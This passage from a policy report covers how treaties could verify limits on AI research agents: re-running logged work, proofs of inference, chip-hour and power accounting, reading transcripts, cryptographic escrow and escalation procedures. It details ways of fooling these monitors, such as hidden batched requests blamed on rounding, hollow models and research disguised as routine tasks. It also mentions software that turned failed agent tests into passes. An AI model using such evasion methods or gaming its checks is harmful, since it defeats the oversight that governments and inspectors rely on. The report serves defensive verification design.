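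In the hard case, the building stands on the territory of the government under suspicion. That government could expel the guards or disconnect the taps, but the hashes would stop arriving and the other side would know at once. Cankaya's argument depends on the other side noticing such interference. A state that wants to cheat without leaving the agreement has to stay hidden, and one failure can expose it, so the inspector can combine several imperfect checks without making any of them unbreakable. The argument is weaker if the state can practise on a copy of the equipment, or if an ambiguous alarm has no consequences.

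Installation is another weak point. The working paper assumes the system is already running correctly and does not cover how to build it securely. A laboratory's contractors might lay a hidden cable before the guards arrive, and existing datacentres contain thousands of cables that inspectors would have to trace.

None of this helps with a datacentre the inspector does not know about. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of AI chips from the factory until their destruction, to check that large numbers have not gone missing. They also consider chips that slow down unless they regularly receive permission to continue. An undeclared datacentre would then soon become useless unless its owner could break the chips' security, so this method also depends on the chips resisting physical attacks. Inspectors would first have to find the chip factories. They might also have to find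 older datacentres, because chips made before the agreement would have no such lock.

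## Checking log entries by re-running work and accounting for capacity

A recording of a laboratory's traffic can show that a reply crossed a cable, but not that the model named in the log produced it. To test that, an inspector can pick committed entries at random and check them by re-execution, which means running the declared model on the declared input again in an isolated room. If the new output matches the recorded one, the entry's model, input and output are correct. The inspector can then count the tokens directly.

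An agent session contains many requests to the model, so the inspector can re-run a few steps instead of the whole session. The input to each step includes what the agent's tools returned, such as the result of a software test, and the re-run uses these results without checking them. If the software around the agent had changed failed tests into passes, as in one of Dai and colleagues' experiments, the model's next reply in the re-run would still match the logged one.

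### Why honest runs can differ

Running the same model twice on the same input often gives slightly different numbers, even without tampering, because chips round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such additions for each token, so the differences sometimes change its reply.

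If inspectors allow for small rounding differences when they re-run work, a laboratory can use rounding as an excuse for cheating. Chips usually process requests in batches. Suppose a laboratory declares batches of eight but runs sixteen requests at a time, eight of them from research agents that it leaves out of the log. The larger batch changes the order of some additions, so the declared replies differ slightly from the inspector's re-run, and the laboratory can blame rounding. It could also blame rounding for differences caused by modified software or by hidden messages in the replies.

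*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of these differences are not random. The experiments used unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two common programs for running models, on rented Nvidia chips. They covered models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, usually with inputs of about 10,000 tokens. When the conditions stayed the same, repeated runs agreed to the last bit, even on different chips of the same type. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, for which certain software adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. Switching to alternative software made the results identical for one of these models, Qwen3 8B.

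For an exact match, the laboratory has to record:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the number format it used to run them;
- how it divided the model among chips;
- the versions of all the software, including any custom code;
- the batch size at each step.

Of the listed items, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds one whole number per step to the log. If a step mixes requests that the model is still processing with requests it is already answering, the log also needs their lengths. In Cankaya's tests, the contents of the other requests never affected the result, so the inspector does not have to see them. The list covers only rounding, so a laboratory that picks tokens partly at random would also have to record its sampling settings and random numbers.

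The inspector does not need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates every rounding decision of four Nvidia chips (the A100, H100, L40 and L40S) on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of the model Qwen3 4B, it predicted all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program failed in one case, on the H100 with a very short input, where Nvidia's software used a proprietary method that the program did not cover.

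Exact matching lets an inspector detect false claims that approximate comparison would miss. Cankaya also tried approximate comparisons between two chips, an A100 and an H100. A false claim about how the laboratory had compressed the model produced differences about 27 times as large as those from changing the chip, so an inspector would notice it. A false batch size produced differences only 1.08 times as large, which an inspector could not distinguish from the effect of the chip. The approximate method would therefore miss the eight hidden requests.

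Even an exact re-run might miss extra requests, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size had no effect while a model was reading inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens. It affected results more reliably while the model was writing after a long input. DeepSeek's V4 models use software designed to give the same result at any batch size, which makes re-runs simpler but means they cannot reveal extra requests at all. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose results depend on whatever the inspector wants to check.

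These experiments covered running models, not training them. Some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although repeatable alternatives exist and some leading developers already prefer them. The imitation program also does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most leading models have this design. Cankaya found that several such models gave repeatable results and expects the program to extend to them.

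### Proofs instead of re-runs

Re-execution requires someone to run the laboratory's secret weights on a machine the inspector trusts. With a zero-knowledge proof, the laboratory instead commits to its weights and produces a short mathematical proof that the committed model gives a certain output for a certain input. The inspector checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The difficulty is that producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected published figures and also ran several of the systems. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a check that needs much less computation and compare it with one of those systems, zkLLM.

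| System and source of the figures | Model | Time to produce | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, its developers' figures | 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | under 200 kB | not given |
| zkLLM, measured by Xia and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | about 25 minutes for 2,048 tokens, extrapolated from one layer | not given | under 1 ms per layer |
| DeepProve, measured by Xia and colleagues | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | 21 minutes for 1,024 tokens | 18 MB | 5 s |
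| zkLLM, timed by Anchuri and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sampled trace (Anchuri and colleagues) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 5.8 ms to commit | 3.4 MB | 12 ms |

The rows come from different machines and settings, so only the last two allow a fairly direct comparison. On one layer of Llama 2, zkLLM took about 250 times as long as the plain computation. Memory is another obstacle. DeepProve needed 260 gigabytes of ordinary memory for its tiny model and failed on a model with 7 billion parameters in every configuration Xia and colleagues tried. The company Attestable claims to prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100. That would be a huge improvement, but the claim comes from the company's own blog and has not been peer reviewed.

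Anchuri and colleagues' method saves time by checking only a small part of the computation. As the model runs, the laboratory commits to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The inspector then picks a random path backwards from the output to the input. At each layer on the path, the laboratory reveals one activation, along with the numbers that went into it and the matching weights, and the inspector checks the arithmetic.

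This works well against a laboratory that substitutes another model and reports its activations honestly. The test distinguished the chat version of Llama 2 from its base version, although their weights are very similar. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge activations for the chat version, and none of about 3.5 million random paths came close to passing. But a laboratory might alter only a single number, and in a layer 4,096 numbers wide, one random path would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of landing on it. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem. Their method also reveals some weights and activations at every check, so it loses some of the secrecy that makes zero-knowledge proofs attractive.

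A valid proof does not show that the chips did much work. Xia and colleagues describe a "hollow" model, which has the declared number of parameters but weights chosen so that a much smaller computation gives the same result. The laboratory could prove its outputs correctly, declare the chip time that a full-sized model would need, and use the time it saved for something else. Ordinary re-execution has a similar weakness, because a laboratory could store an old reply and declare it again as new work. The inspector would have to look for duplicates and examine the weights for hollowness.

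The laboratory doesn't have to prove every entry. Xia and colleagues suggest committing to the computation as it happens and producing proofs later, on demand or for a random sample. At zkLLM's published speed, 300 proofs of 2,048 tokens each would take one chip less than three days. That is already manageable for small models. For the much larger models that laboratories use internally, exact re-execution looks more practical, provided the two sides can agree on a secure place to do it.

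### How many entries to check

Suppose a share f of the log's entries is false. One entry drawn at random is genuine with probability 1 − f. If the inspector draws n entries independently, the chance that all of them are genuine is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false entry is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the entries are false and the inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of entries that are false.

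The chance that a given number of random checks finds a false entry depends on the share of entries that are false, whatever the size of the log, but a small share of a large log can still represent a lot of computing. A log that grows by 90,000 entries an hour has about 65 million after a month. If 1,000 of those are false, 300 checks have less than a 0.5% chance of finding one. A laboratory could exploit this by putting its forbidden work into a few very long sessions. The inspector can counter it by drawing chip-hours at random instead of entries, which makes a session of a thousand chip-hours a thousand times as likely to be checked as a session of one. In the formula, f then becomes the false share of chip-hours.

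The formula also assumes that every check of a false entry exposes it. If a check succeeds only with probability d, the chance of catching at least one false entry becomes 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ. With 1% false entries and d = 0.5, 300 checks give a 78% chance. An exact re-run brings d close to one if the entry names the wrong model, but d may be much lower if the entry misstates the purpose.

Re-running the work takes a manageable amount of computing. Cankaya considers 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. About 30 large server processors could re-run them in a day, including the extra work of imitating the AI chips' rounding. Agents often work with much longer texts. For 32,000 sequences of 100,000 tokens, the same method gives several thousand processors, so an inspector would probably prefer AI chips of the declared type.

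Checking more entries does not help find missing ones, because inspectors sampling the log cannot select a session that was never logged. If every logged entry is genuine, f and P are both zero, however many entries are checked.

### What a cheat stands to lose

Cankaya assumes the laboratory is a covert adversary, a concept from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary cheats wherever it finds a gap but complies if monitoring is likely to expose it. The inspector therefore only has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating, even if cheating remains possible.

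A simple calculation shows what that takes. Suppose cheating brings a gain G if it goes unnoticed and a loss L if the inspector detects it, with probability P. The expected result is (1 − P)G − PL, so cheating pays only if

P < G / (G + L)

A loss of just over one-nineteenth of the gain is enough to deter at a 95% chance of detection, but at a 5% chance the loss has to be more than nineteen times the gain. Anchuri and colleagues similarly argue that a heavy enough penalty can deter a rational company that sells AI services, even if each check is unlikely to expose it.

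Such a provider loses money or customers. A state's loss, L, is harder to estimate because it depends on what the other side would do with the evidence. The gain may also be enormous. A government that expects to reach superintelligence before anyone can punish it may treat L as close to zero, and no realistic number of checks would then deter it. Random checks should work better against a laboratory or government that wants a moderate advantage and expects to keep dealing with the other side for years.

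A covert adversary would also look for the least risky way to cheat. If random re-runs make false entries risky but cannot detect missing ones, the adversary will leave the forbidden work out of the log. The inspector therefore needs a check that makes omissions risky too.

### Adding up the chip-hours

A known number of chips can do only so much work in a month. If the laboratory has to account for all of the chips' time, any agents it runs without logging must use time that the log records as spent on something else.

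Consider an invented site with 10,000 identical chips and a 30-day month. The chips have 10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million hours available, and the laboratory declares the following:

| Declared use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Agents | 3,600,000 |
| Training and experiments | 2,520,000 |
| Repairs and restarts | 360,000 |
| Idle time | 720,000 |
| Total | 7,200,000 |

The total is correct, but the laboratory can make any list of entries add up to it, so the inspector has to find out whether the declared work needed that much time. For the agents, the inspector re-runs a sample of their work, measures how many tokens a chip processes in an hour, and divides the declared tokens by that rate to get the chip-hours needed. Training and experiments need a similar estimate.

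Suppose the inspector can do this to within 5%. The first two rows total 6.12 million chip-hours, so the margin is 306,000 chip-hours. In the earlier example log entry, an agent used half a chip-hour in a 40-minute session, which is equivalent to keeping three-quarters of a chip busy. An agent running nonstop for a 720-hour month would use 0.75 × 720 = 540 chip-hours, so the margin could hide about 570 such agents.

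If the chips in that row were secretly working during their reported idle time, they could run another 1,330 agents, bringing the hidden total to 1,900. Under a treaty that allowed 2,000 research agents, the laboratory could run nearly twice the permitted number without causing a discrepancy in the accounts.

The same percentages leave room for more hidden work at a bigger site. With 100,000 chips, the 5% margin alone would be enough to run about 5,700 agents. The laboratory could also free up capacity by secretly running its declared work 20% faster. It would then need only 5.1 million chip-hours for that work and would have just over a million left. An exact re-run would expose the faster software if it changed the rounding, but not if it gave identical results.

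Capacity accounting is still the best way to limit what a laboratory can leave out of the log at a known site, and the inspector can lower that limit by measuring more accurately. To hide 10,000 agents at this site, a laboratory would need 5.4 million chip-hours, far more than the idle time and the margin combined.

### What a power meter adds

Working chips usually draw more electricity than idle ones, so a meter on the power supply might show whether chips reported as idle really were. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much work a laboratory could hide from such a meter if it tried. The paper finds that power measurements alone are a weak constraint on hidden work.

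The meter measures total energy, which has three parts:

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

Here C₁ is the number of declared operations and C₂ the number of hidden ones, r₁ and r₂ are the energy each kind of operation takes, and E₀ is the energy the machine uses for everything other than computing. The inspector knows E and C₁ but not the other quantities, all of which the laboratory can influence. For example, an operation takes less energy if the numbers are mostly zeros, because fewer transistors switch.

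On Nvidia's A100, an operation in the common 16-bit format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The inspector has to allow for the higher figure because an honest laboratory might need that much. A laboratory could therefore do its declared work at the lower figure and use the leftover energy for hidden work, possibly in a simpler 8-bit format that took as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation. Idle power also varied, from 63 watts on a cold chip to 96 watts just after heavy work.

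Kimpson and colleagues express the result as β, the most hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, as a share of everything the chip could have done in the declared format over the whole period. If h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, their measurements give approximately

β = the smaller of h × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − h)

The first expression is the limit set by energy. It rises with h because more declared work can hide more undeclared work, and the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the power the machine uses apart from computing. The second is the limit set by time. It falls with h because less of the chip is free, and it contains a 2 because the A100 can run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The two limits meet when h is about 0.42, where β = 1.16. The chip is then free 58% of the time, and at double speed it could do more hidden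 operations than a full period of normal work contains.

This is a worst case, and a laboratory may not be able to meet all the favourable conditions at once. To see what was possible in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared honest and cheating runs that used the same total energy. The cheating runs did the declared work on data that took less energy to process, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. The most they hid was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true limit lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

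More information would help the inspector considerably:

| What the inspector can also rely on | Upper limit on β |
|---|---|
| The declared number format only | 1.16 |
| Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two realistic AI workloads | 0.071 |
| The chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 |

Each row adds to the ones above it. The second row requires the inspector to know the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation, but no method of observing clock speed is ready for use. If the inspector does not know the clock speed, β stays at about 1 even after a re-run. The third row assumes something about the cheat's plans that the inspector cannot check.

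All these figures also assume that nobody can tamper with the meter and that the declared work really ran. Kimpson and colleagues treat the meter as free of measurement noise as well. A power meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran. Re-execution can help with that, though stored replies and hollow models remain a problem. The measurements came from A100s, an older chip, and used the chips' own energy counters instead of an outside meter. An outside meter would also register cooling and power-supply losses, which would widen the uncertainty.

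Kimpson and colleagues do not give a limit for a whole datacentre, where the laboratory could choose how to spread work among thousands of chips. As a rough guide only, 0.059 of the invented site's capacity would be about 425,000 chip-hours, enough for nearly 800 agents. So even the most favourable result would not let an inspector enforce a cap to within a few hundred agents at a site of that size, though it could expose a laboratory that secretly used most of its chips.

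### The purpose of the work

These checks measure how much work the chips did or confirm which model did it, but they don't show what the work was for. Two agents might use the same model, the same number of tokens and nearly the same electricity, even though one is repairing a billing program and the other a program for training the next model.

The invented site's 3.6 million chip-hours would support about 6,670 agents. Suppose the log labels 2,000 of them as AI research and the rest as customer or office work, but 1,000 of the rest are also doing AI research. Every re-run would match, the chip-hours would add up, and the meter would show nothing unusual. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that changes in power over time might help distinguish training from running a model, but these changes would not distinguish one agent's programming work from another's.

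The inspector therefore has to judge the purpose from the agent's instructions, files and code. Re-running the work confirms that the declared model would have written these replies. A person or a screening program can then read them and apply the treaty's definition of research.

A reasonably good reader can easily detect deception on this scale. About 21% of the agents outside the research category have a false label. If sessions are of similar length and the reader recognises half of the mislabelled sessions, 30 random checks have a 97% chance of exposing at least one. Detecting deception would take far more checks if only 1% of entries were false.

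A laboratory that expected this would try to make its research look ordinary. It could divide a problem into small programming tasks, each with no obvious connection to AI, and give them to separate agents. If the reader recognised only 2% of such sessions, the same 30 checks would have about a 12% chance of success. The inspector could make more checks, or ask to see the sessions that started and used each task, but would then read much more of the laboratory's work.

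## What inspection would reveal, and how to handle ambiguous findings

An inspector who reads agents' sessions to find out what they were for will also learn how the laboratory does its research. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this kind of problem to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit later. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their argument to AI, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

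### What a rival could learn at each level

| What the inspector receives | What it helps to check | What a rival could also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly totals of agents, tokens and chip-hours | Whether declared use stays under a general cap | Computing capacity, and how fast its use is growing |
| Totals by task category | Whether research stays under its own cap | Which kinds of research the laboratory is expanding or dropping |
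| Individual entries, with times and model versions | Whether the totals match the entries | When new models arrive, and how teams organise their agents |
| Transcripts | Whether the task labels are right | Methods, code, failed experiments and customers' data |

A long series of totals is informative, even if each one looks harmless. Daley warns that aggregate figures could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this information with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. It could also store the figures and analyse them again with better AI in five years, so the host has to consider what its rival could work out later as well as today.

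Task categories reveal a laboratory's priorities. If the share of agents working on long-term memory for AI models rose from 2% to 15% in three months, a rival who saw those figures would learn where the laboratory expects progress without seeing any code. Broader categories would reveal less but make it easier to hide research among other work.

Transcripts are the most damaging because they contain the lab's methods, including the failures that a competitor would otherwise have to pay to discover. They may also contain the private data of people who never agreed to an inspection. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites reports that data brokers sold chatbot transcripts in which healthcare workers had entered patient information. Inspectors were not involved, but their archives would be attractive targets for the same reason. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a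 study of AI systems that argue before a judge, finds that even accurate transcripts can gradually reveal something a participant meant to hide. It recommends assessing the total disclosed over time, including what people can infer when an exchange ends early.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has detailed rules for inspecting a place that also holds unrelated secrets. When one member state accuses another, the accused state must give inspectors as much access as it can. To protect national security, it may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It can also restrict inspectors to a certain number of buildings, as long as it lets them choose which ones.

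A host that holds something back must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way, for example by partly lifting a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors begin with the least intrusive methods, keep nothing irrelevant, and must finish within 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. No citizen of the accusing or accused country may serve on the team, but the accuser can send an observer.

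Several of these rules would suit an AI laboratory. American companies would probably have less to fear from a team without Chinese members, and the ban on keeping irrelevant material would limit what reached Beijing. But the rule on computers causes a problem because most of the evidence at an AI laboratory is on them, whereas a blank screen at a chemical plant may hide little that matters to the inspection. If the laboratory logged off the system that assigns jobs to chips, it would have to offer a good substitute, such as a count by a program that both sides had examined.

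The host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the site. While they wait, the inspectors may watch the exits and search vehicles, but a laboratory could stop its AI agents and delete their files in minutes. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on the hourly commitments to establish what the log contained before the inspection was announced.

### Yes-or-no answers and alerts

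The chemical test for presence or absence has a digital equivalent. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how one party can run an agreed program on private data and prove the result to another party without revealing anything else. An inspector could ask whether more than 15,000 research agents ran on any day in March, and receive only "yes" or "no".

Repeated questions can undo this protection. An inspector who can choose a new threshold each time can ask whether the number was above 16,000, then above 8,000 or 24,000, halving the range with every answer. Fifteen questions are enough to find any whole number from 0 to 32,767. The treaty should therefore fix the thresholds and limit how often the inspector may ask.

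A threshold alert reports only when a count approaches its limit, say at 90% of the cap. The program should also send a signed all-clear at fixed times, because silence could mean that it has stopped. Alerts would suit a government that mainly wants warning of a sudden surge, but they would reveal little about a laboratory that stayed at 85% of the cap by mislabelling its agents.

### A sealed declaration that opens in stages

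A state may be willing to disclose information later but not now. If North Korea listed all its nuclear sites at the start of disarmament talks, the United States would have a list of targets should the talks collapse. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea commit cryptographically to the whole list at the start and reveal it gradually. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) explored a similar idea for counting warheads.

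The 2019 design covers the map of North Korea with a grid of 151,200 points about a mile apart. Each point has its own leaf at the bottom of a Merkle tree, and the leaf holds a commitment to either a description of the site there or a statement that there is no site. Only 100 to 200 points would have a site. North Korea would publish the root of the tree, which fits on a slip of paper, and could later open the commitment for any point without revealing the others.

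Each site's record has two layers. The outer layer contains a random number from North Korea, another from the inspectors, the type of site, its location and status, and a hash of the inner layer. The inspectors' number shows that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it. The inner layer lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium, and can stay sealed until shortly before a visit.

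The two countries then agree on a freeze, so that nothing moves between sites, and inspectors visit the sites one at a time. Each correct entry makes the rest of the list more believable. The United States would gain confidence faster by choosing sites at random, but North Korea may prefer to begin with those that are already known. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates and North Korea has to prove whether its sealed list includes them. If it does, the site can wait for its planned inspection; otherwise it gets a special inspection.

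### Adapting the escrow to a laboratory

In an ordinary log, an omitted session leaves no trace. The North Korean grid avoids this by requiring a statement about every location, even an empty one. A laboratory could do the same for every chip and every hour. For the invented site with 10,000 chips, the procedure might be:

1. At the start of each hour, the inspector sends the laboratory a new random number.
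2. At the end of the hour, the laboratory writes a record for every chip. The outer layer contains the inspector's number and whether the chip was busy. A second layer gives the model, the number of agents and the task category, and a third contains the transcripts. Each layer has its own salt.
3. The laboratory puts the 10,000 records in a tree and deposits the root. Proving one record later takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.
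4. Every month, the inspector draws 300 chip-hours at random. The laboratory opens the first two layers for all of them, and the third for 30 of them, which software reads in the isolated room.
5. If a tip concerns 40 particular chips on 12 March, the inspector asks for those records along with several hundred random ones, to avoid showing the laboratory what it suspects.

The laboratory can still lie, but it can no longer hide work just by leaving it out of the log. If a chip ran unlogged research agents, the laboratory has to record the chip as idle or doing something else, and readings from a network tap or a power meter might contradict that record.

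The adaptation is weaker than the original in two ways. First, North Korea's grid covers the whole country, whereas this one covers only the chips that the inspector knows about. The host government could add a second escrow, using Philippe and colleagues' map, to commit to the location of every datacentre. Second, inspectors can still count a missile under a freeze a year later, but an agent finishes its work within hours. If the record stays sealed for a year, the inspector depends entirely on evidence that somebody saved at the time.

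Delay protects secrets, since a method that is valuable in March may be public by September. But it also postpones the discovery of any cheating.

### The less the inspector sees, the more the test matters

A person reading a transcript can notice something odd that no rule anticipated. An inspector who sees only a program's one-word result loses that chance, and so has to be confident that the agreed test covers every important form of cheating. Nuclear experts have long faced this difficulty with devices that check whether an object is a real warhead. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) sets three requirements for such a check: it should accept real warheads, reject fakes and reveal no secrets. By then, fear of revealing secrets had kept states from using warhead authentication for more than fifty years.

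The laboratory wants to read all of the test's code, in case the program steals secrets. The inspector may want to keep part of it hidden because, as Harack points out, a party that knows exactly what the test looks for can comply with its wording while defeating its purpose. Harack and colleagues list open infrastructure with secret test content among their best practices. If the output can only be "yes" or "no", and both sides have checked the part that sends it, even a dishonest hidden test can leak only one bit per answer.

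A test's reliability also depends on how accurately its software classifies data. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a program that checks whether agents obey European data protection law. The program made no mistakes when its data classification was perfect. When the researchers introduced errors in 10% of classifications for each category, up to 12% of attacks succeeded and the program wrongly flagged up to 16% of legitimate behaviour.

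Disguised research is probably harder to recognise, but those figures illustrate the consequences. If an inspector's software screened 300 sessions, three of them mislabelled, and wrongly flagged 16% of the rest, it would flag about 48 correctly labelled sessions and at most three mislabelled ones. A treaty that counted every flag as a breach would soon collapse, so someone has to examine the flagged sessions more closely.

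### When a check fails

Suppose 400,000 chip-hours are missing from the laboratory's accounts for March. A meter may have failed, or an engineer may have recorded repairs as idle time. The missing hours would also be enough to run about 740 undeclared agents for the month. Even if hidden agents did use them, inspectors might not be able to tell whether the government, the laboratory, a single team or the agents themselves were responsible. An outside intruder might also have falsified the records to provoke a crisis.

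False alarms are very likely in a large inspection scheme. If 20 sites are each checked monthly, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91%. Under MAIM, a government that mistook the first one for a sign of an intelligence recursion might sabotage a datacentre whose operators had done nothing wrong, and the sabotage would also destroy evidence that could have revealed the mistake.

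A treaty can prevent some ambiguity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how nuclear treaties made some weapons easy to tell apart and had states open roofs so that satellites could see missiles. The START I treaty banned encrypting data from missile tests. An AI treaty could similarly reserve marked chips for research agents and forbid agents from exchanging encrypted messages.

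For the rest, the parties need an agreed order of steps. The Chemical Weapons Convention again offers a model, since Gade (2013), a former chief inspector, explains that a member can ask another to clarify a matter it considers ambiguous before demanding an inspection. A similar ladder for a laboratory might look like this, with invented deadlines:

| Step | What the laboratory discloses | Days after the mismatch |
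|---|---|---|
| Question | A written explanation | 2 |
| Nearby records | Sealed records for neighbouring chips and hours, with repair reports | 5 |
| Software check | Transcripts, to agreed programs in the isolated room | 10 |
| Human reading | A few transcripts, to readers from a third country, who may also interview staff | 20 |
| Visit | The site itself, under managed access | 30 |

Most faults should be resolved at the first or second step, with little loss of secrecy. An honest laboratory may want to reveal more than it has to. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells the officials who escort inspectors to protect a plant's secrets but also to clear up doubts during the inspection.

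Escalating an inspection too quickly does harm even if nobody attacks. A rival that wanted to read transcripts could treat every small discrepancy as grounds for suspicion, so each escalation should require a specific unanswered question and the approval of more than one party.

Excusing every mismatch is just as dangerous, because a laboratory would learn which excuses work. The inspector should therefore count the unexplained ones. If a site normally has ten unexplained faults a month, chance alone would produce twenty or more in fewer than one month in 250. That assumes the faults are independent, and a single software error could cause all of them, so a high count justifies another step up the ladder but not a finding that the laboratory broke the rules. A laboratory that refuses that step should face consequences for refusing. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define lack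 of cooperation as a procedural violation, even without proof of what it conceals.

Daley suggests that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated responses, such as more inspections or a suspension of market access. Deciding who judges the evidence may be harder. In 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to distinguish underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not conclusions from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

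### Would any state accept this?

The best argument that nobody would agree to inspection concerns the country in the lead. If its leaders believe that a large enough advantage in AI will be permanent, they have no reason to warn their rival that they are about to gain one. Daley concedes that a leader in that position would have no incentive to take part. Inspection would also help the weaker laboratory more, since it has more to learn from the other's methods. Intelligence agencies or the armed forces may use the same chips as the laboratory, and they would object to inspection even if the company did not.

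The history is discouraging too. States balked at warhead authentication because of smaller disclosures than these, and negotiators never agreed on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because of concerns about commercial secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes substantial political will, and adds that the United States might not need cooperation if export controls and strong security preserved its lead.

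One reply is that inspection would be reciprocal. A government that opened its own laboratories would get warning of a surge in its rival's, and that warning is valuable if neither side expects a small lead to last. Reciprocal inspection works best between countries that are nearly equal, and poorly if one is confident of winning.

Inspectors' access can also be narrow. Baker and colleagues, for example, would exempt smaller projects. Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify rules on computing in datacentres without unacceptable exposure, but could after five years of serious effort.

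Arms control also offers some encouraging precedents. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. Private industry has accepted foreign inspectors too. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, most declared industrial facilities in each member state are eligible for routine international inspection, according to DESNZ, the British energy ministry. But those inspectors look for certain chemicals and can ignore most of a company's valuable knowledge, whereas in an AI laboratory the evidence and the valuable knowledge are often in the same file.

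These replies are persuasive for totals, alerts and yes-or-no checks between rivals who both fear a surprise, but much less so for transcripts. It seems very unlikely that Washington or Beijing would let the other's officials read transcripts, so the human readers would probably need to come from a country both trusted.

### How long an agreement could last

Even two willing governments will pay only so much for monitoring, and how much monitoring they need depends on how quickly a cheat could get ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause in AI development between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower may secretly resume work, and the leader resumes too if it finds out in time.

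Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's example, the catch-up time, which is the leader's response window (w), is 12 months if the follower cheats at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheats after one year, and 5.74 months if it cheats after two.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without a timely response gets 3.2, and one that the other side catches in time gets 1.0, because the race resumes. Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce if somebody cheated. The chance of a finding within the window is then 1 − e^(−mw), and complying is at least as good as cheating if

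2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

which simplifies to m ≥ 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions hold only while the window is at least 6.89 months. It falls below that after 18.9 months of the pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
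|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Responding to a finding takes one month | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, fixed the window for catching a cheating leader at 12 months, and assumed that falling behind during the pause is decisive. Even when cooperation can hold, a race is still possible. Deterrence in the model also falls well short of reliable detection, since at the start a cheat has a 68% chance of not being caught in time.

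Still, the model shows why procedures for protecting secrets have to be quick. If a government waited for a 30-day ladder to end before responding, it would lose about four months of the agreement. If records stayed sealed for six months, the initial 12-month window would shrink to six months, and the agreement could not hold even at the start.

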